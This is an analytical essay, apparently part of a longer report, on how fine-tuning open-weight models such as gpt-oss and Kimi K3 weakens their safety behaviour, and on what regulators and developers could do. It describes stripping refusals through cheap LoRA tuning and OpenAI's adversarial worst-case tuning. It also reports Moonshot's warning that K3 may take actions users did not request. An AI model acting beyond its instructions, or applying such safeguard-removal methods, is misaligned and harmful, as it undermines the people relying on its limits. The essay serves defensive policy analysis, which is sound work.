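Three US state laws on advanced AI apply to almost no companies that tune models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

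Thomson Reuters is large enough but used only about a 280th of the compute required. Harvey's reported recurring revenue is below the revenue threshold, and its training run is estimated to have used less than a hundredth of the compute required. Cursor comes closest, but if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 36 trillion tokens, Cursor's own share of Composer 2.5's compute was about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. SpaceX may have duties for the models it trains from scratch, and a future version of Composer could also reach the compute threshold.

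New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers and take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws would require an ordinary company to test a model it has tuned, and a company that tunes a frontier developer's open weights doesn't take on the developer's duties. Hacker and Holweg point out that product liability and negligence law still apply to such a company in the United States.

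### Three ways to regulate tuning

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung weigh three options for policymakers in the EU and Britain, and each has a good argument behind it.

Regulating downstream developers directly would put the duty on the organisation that knows what it changed. Upstream developers can't predict every use of their weights, and they rarely see the tuned model. Lawmakers could limit the rules to companies whose changes are likely to create unacceptable risk, and require them to test for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. Identifying those companies would be difficult because there are thousands of downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals. Selecting them by safety test results would require every developer to run the test first, and the cost would burden small firms most.

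The best argument for regulating upstream developers instead is that there are few of them, and they have the money and expertise. One improvement to a starting model could protect every product built on it, whereas thousands of firms would otherwise have to fix the same weakness themselves. Upstream developers could add safeguards that are harder to remove, or restrict what customers of a hosted tuning service may do. With open weights, however, they have to add any safeguards before release. Strict duties might encourage them to forbid useful modifications or to stop releasing weights. No upstream safeguard would help the customer with the recalled heater, because the upstream developer doesn't know about the recall.

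The third option is to publish guidance and clarify how liability law applies to tuning, without passing new rules. This suits the current evidence of harm, since Williams, Schuett and Anderljung found surprisingly few verifiable examples of damage from downstream modification, though they suggest this may be because the cause is hard to prove. Guidance could describe a simple check of the model before and after tuning, and the prospect of a lawsuit would give firms a reason to run it. But compensation comes only after the harm, so it would be inadequate if a tuned model helped somebody make a biological weapon.

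They recommend voluntary guidance now and, wherever lawmakers regulate upstream developers, some duties for those developers to reduce the risks from tuning. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers only if those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for a retailer, because the harms it is likely to cause are local and can be compensated. It makes less sense for a company that tunes a highly capable model for biology or hacking, because the first evidence of harm could be a disaster.

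Their paper doesn't examine duties for hosting companies and tuning services in detail, although it lists hosting providers as a separate part of the supply chain. Placing duties on these providers might reach more ordinary firms at lower cost, since most companies that tune seem to use outside partners. A rule could require a hosted service to run a basic safety comparison and send the results to its customer. Firms that train on their own machines would not be covered, but they are the most likely to have an engineer who can run the comparison.

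## Releasing weights that others will tune: gpt-oss and Kimi K3

A developer that publishes weights can't supervise how people use them, so it has to decide in advance which users to plan for. A careful user reads the documentation and tests the tuned model. A hostile user deliberately trains the model for harm. A careless user trains it on harmless data, such as a retailer's support logs, and never checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. The evidence on ordinary companies mostly concerns careless users. OpenAI and Moonshot prepared very differently for all three kinds of user when they released gpt-oss in August 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

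### gpt-oss: training a hostile version first

OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it to stop refusing requests, then using RL to improve its skills in biology and computer security. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise.

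The researchers compared the hostile version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. The hostile version did worse than o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The logic is sound as far as it goes, but a test like this can only underestimate the worst case:

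$$\max_{T\in\text{tried}}h(T(A))\;\le\;\max_{T\in\text{possible}}h(T(A))$$

Here $A$ is the released model, $T$ is a way of training it further, and $h$ measures how dangerous the result is. OpenAI has more money and skill than most attackers, which narrows the gap between the two sides. But attackers can keep trying for years and use methods that didn't exist in 2025. The larger model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and OpenAI can't recall any of those copies.

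The exercise also covers the gravest harms that careless users might cause, since a retailer that trains on questions about parcels is very unlikely to produce a better bioweapons assistant than specialists who were trying to. It offers little guidance on smaller harms. The researchers deliberately removed the refusals at the start, so their results can't show how easily refusals disappear by accident.

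In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that some companies will need to add safeguards to match the protections around the models it runs on its own servers. It also advises developers not to show users the model's raw reasoning without filtering it. A careful company can act on both pieces of advice, but the engineer in the worked run, who read just enough to pick a rank and a batch size, might never see them.

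### What came with Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to users of its service in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 45 benchmarks for reasoning, coding, office work and vision. None is mainly a safety test, though Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark includes some security and safety-related tasks. The card reports that GPT-5.5 refused three of that benchmark's 80 tasks and that ten triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard. It gives no such figure for K3.

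Moonshot also published a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release, Diogenes / Oratis lists a cyber-capability evaluation among the results but doesn't specify who ran it.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that the model can be too proactive because it was trained heavily on long, difficult tasks. When a request is ambiguous, K3 may make decisions that the user didn't ask for. A support chatbot built on it might issue a refund when a customer had only asked whether one was possible. Moonshot recommends putting explicit limits in the system prompt.

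That remedy relies on the model following its instructions, and in the research Thomson Reuters cited, this was the main ability that models lost after simple tuning. A company could write the recommended limits, tune K3 on its own data and end up with a model that follows them less reliably. Neither the card nor the launch post gives advice on fine-tuning.

The licence on Moonshot AI's download page expressly allows fine-tuning, and its only condition on behaviour is that users obey the law. It doesn't require anyone to test a tuned model or to preserve the original model's refusals. Moonshot provides the weights "as is" and disclaims liability for their output.

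The separate agreement that Moonshot requires from larger model services also covers companies that let customers fine-tune K3. It doesn't cover software that uses the model only within particular features, so Harvey's Tenet probably doesn't need the agreement. But K3 keeps the Kimi K2.5 licence's display rule for products earning more than $20 million a month, and Harvey's recurring revenue is about $33 million a month. The licence waives both requirements for purely internal use and for companies that use K3 through Moonshot or a certified hosting partner.

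### The government test

Four days before the weights came out, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. In one test, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

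In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American closed models to measure the models' full ability, but those safeguards remain on in the public versions.

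The test had little chance of changing the release, because Moonshot had already announced the date. The testers ran only a selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and UK AISI planned more once it could get the weights. Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

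| User | What gpt-oss offered or assumed | What Kimi K3 offered or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Will read the model card and add safeguards | Will write limits into the system prompt |
| Careless | Gets the same warning as the careful user | Gets no tuning advice in the card or launch post |
| Hostile | Can gain little, judging by OpenAI's own attempt | Must obey the law |

Both developers left careless users to find out for themselves what ordinary tuning does. But OpenAI measured what hostile users could do, which is a much better basis for a release decision than a licence condition that criminals will ignore.

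### Why an evaluation doesn't carry over to derivatives

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that an evaluation of a released model reveals little about the models people make from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety evaluation tests one particular set of weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can change them.
3. Small, cheap changes can remove the safe behaviour that the evaluation measured.
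4. Nobody has to evaluate the changed model before using it.
5. So a model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and nobody may notice.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which has good evidence behind it. Toh and Jain cite a team that used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, and another that needed only about 100 examples. Research on Alpaca and Dolly had already shown that tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training, though to a lesser degree.

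The original evaluation is still useful. Its findings about a model's capabilities carry over to tuned versions better than its findings about refusals. If K3 can't turn a browser flaw into a full attack, a version tuned on returns policies almost certainly can't either, but it may well refuse less. Many derivatives also stay close to their starting model. LoRA barely changed the safety of three of the four models that Taraghi and colleagues tuned, and some of the models in the NICT audit became more cautious.

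Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models shouldn't be downloadable. They would offer those models only to vetted organisations, with records of who used them, and keep open weights for less capable ones. This makes sense against hostile users, because more capable models can do more harm. But it wouldn't help the retailer's customers, because Llama 3 8B would stay freely available and an engineer could damage its refusals as easily as before.

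A better evaluation for careless users would test a sample of fine-tuned versions. Before release, the developer could tune its model on ten ordinary datasets, such as support chats, summaries and translations, using the default settings of each of two popular toolkits. It could publish how much refusals and over-refusals changed in each of the 20 versions. If each run were as large as the retailer's, all 20 would take about one fifty-thousandth of the computation used to train Llama 3 8B. The results would show whether the model tends to lose its refusals easily, which the retailer could consider when choosing a starting model, but they wouldn't guarantee how the retailer's own chatbot would behave.

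### The case for releasing the weights

Moonshot had a commercial reason to release K3's weights. Three days after the launch, it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that open weights let a developer use the capacity other companies have already built. This is especially attractive to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

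Customers gain from a choice of suppliers. On the day of the release, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the model marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, so competition hadn't yet made the model cheaper, but customers could switch hosts without changing models. A company that relies on a closed model can't switch to another host when the provider retires the model.

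The privacy argument for open-weight models depends heavily on the model's size. A firm can run the smaller gpt-oss model on a good office computer and keep customer records in the building. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3, so an ordinary firm would have to send its data to a hosting company and rely on the contract to protect it.

In Krywko's article, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, also worries that an open-weight model might "phone home" with a company's data, since outsiders can't fully examine how the developer made it. Weights are only numbers and can't send data, but the code that comes with them can. Hugging Face's standard instructions for loading K3 include a setting that runs code from the download. A cautious engineer would read that code first or block the machine's internet access.

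Outside research is probably the strongest public benefit of releasing weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* summarises the usual argument that wide access lets more researchers audit models and find weaknesses together. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Most experiments on how tuning affects refusals also used open weights.

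The testers in the K3 evaluation could study the model most thoroughly once they had the weights, but by then everybody else had them too. A developer could avoid this by giving trusted testers the weights several weeks early and waiting for their results before setting a release date.

Downstream companies can also make a model behave better. Thomson Reuters made its large model much more politically neutral, although its other two safety scores fell. A company that wants K3 to refuse hacking requests can train it to. But only that company's users get the improved model, and hostile users can still use the original.

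How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already get. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* recommends that anyone who claims withholding a model delays misuse name the people it would delay, list their alternatives and estimate how much the new model adds. In July 2026, a hostile user without access to a closed model could already download GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, K3 would have taken that person six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, which is a real increase but much smaller than the increase over having no model.

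Price also matters. The same paper reports UK AISI's estimates that a long simulated attack of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget might prefer about 39 attempts with the DeepSeek model to one with GLM-5.2, even if each attempt were less likely to succeed.

Withholding K3's weights would change almost nothing for a careless user like the retailer, which would tune an older model instead. The older models are all already public.

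### What a developer could ship for ordinary tuners

A developer could do more for the retailer by publishing a few extra files with the weights.

The easiest is a set of safety examples to mix into the training data. Hsiung and colleagues found that mixing in such examples works much better when a model is tuned for a narrow task than when it is tuned on general instructions. At the 3% share they tested, the retailer would add about 155 examples to its 5,000 conversations, which would add about 30 updates to a run of 939. The set should include harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse them.

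Hostile users could reverse the examples and train the model to answer, but this would hardly help them, because public collections of harmful requests already exist and removing refusals takes little compute. A company whose upstream developer ships no such examples could try making them by giving the starting model harmful requests and keeping its refusals. Fraser and colleagues found that models lose less safety when they train on their own answers, though they tested this with ordinary questions.

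A ready-made test suite would help more, because it would also reveal the losses that the examples failed to prevent. Developers already know how to document a repeatable test. Moonshot's model card, for example, gives the temperature, software and number of runs behind many of K3's scores. A safety suite would need the same detail, and it should run as a script that takes the company's own system prompt and tests both models. Developers would also have to replace the questions from time to time, because public questions tend to end up in training data, where a model can learn the expected answers.

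The evidence for safer default recipes is weaker, because studies disagree about how much training settings affect safety. Lyu and colleagues offer the most promising advice, which is to tune without a safety prompt and then add one when the product goes live. A developer could put this in the example script that engineers copy.

Developers could also explain which data formats suit their model. K3 always reasons before it answers, and Moonshot warns that its output can become very unstable if software doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it. A retailer's chat logs contain no reasoning. Moonshot is in the best position to test whether training on such logs causes problems, and a paragraph on what it finds could save users many wasted training runs.

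A separate filter model checks what goes into and comes out of the chatbot. It has its own weights, so tuning the chatbot doesn't weaken it. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release. Hostile users can switch them off, but a careless company will probably leave the filter on if the standard installation includes it. In October 2025, OpenAI released filter models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify text according to a policy written by the company using them.

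Filters also make mistakes, and harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 conversations a week, ten of them include a dangerous request, and the tuned chatbot answers one of the ten. A filter that catches 80% of dangerous answers would let one through about every five weeks. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of harmless replies, about 100 customers a week would get no answer about their parcels. The retailer could pass blocked conversations to a human agent, but it would have to plan for the extra work.

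### Safeguards that survive tuning

All of these measures need some cooperation from the downstream company, whereas a safeguard inside the weights would need none if it survived further training. Casper and colleagues write that any model's safeguards can be undone with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them as laborious as possible.

The best-supported approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, because teaching a model something it never learned is harder than removing a refusal. Studies cited by Casper and colleagues found that such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But Wallace and colleagues tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

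This kind of filtering does little for the retailer. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best for whole fields of science and doesn't produce lasting safeguards for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Ordinary tuning weakens those tendencies. A model could therefore resist an attacker who wants help with a virus but, after ordinary tuning, explain which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. No developer could filter out that information, because it is common knowledge.

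Other researchers are working on training methods that make safe behaviour harder to remove. They usually judge these methods by whether a determined attacker can defeat them. That standard is right for safeguards against bioweapons, but it may lead developers to discard methods that would be good enough for ordinary companies. The retailer's run makes 939 updates on conversations about parcels, and nobody is trying to remove the model's safe behaviour. A safeguard that an attacker could defeat for $200 might easily survive that run. Researchers could check this by reporting results for harmless and hostile tuning separately.

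Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which apply directly to these two releases. Nobody knows how to filter out knowledge of attacking computers without also removing what defenders need, and governments worried most about K3's hacking skills. Filtering also has to work in many languages, and developers may discover its errors only at the end of a long, expensive training run. A model might also work out dangerous information from harmless documents that passed the filter.

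Another open problem is how to release a model in stages. K3 was available on Moonshot's service for about 11 days before the weights came out, which gave outside testers a short time to examine it. A staged release is supposed to let the developer change its plans if something goes wrong, which is hard to do when the release date is fixed.

Tracing models after release is difficult too. If a researcher found that a starting model lost its refusals unusually easily, the company that released it would have no list of the companies to warn. Composer 2's origin became public only because a developer read Cursor's network traffic. Moonshot's licence could partly solve this, because larger companies that host or tune K3 for others may need an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to pass on warnings and to require a safety check before and after each customer's tuning, though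 the published licence terms include neither.
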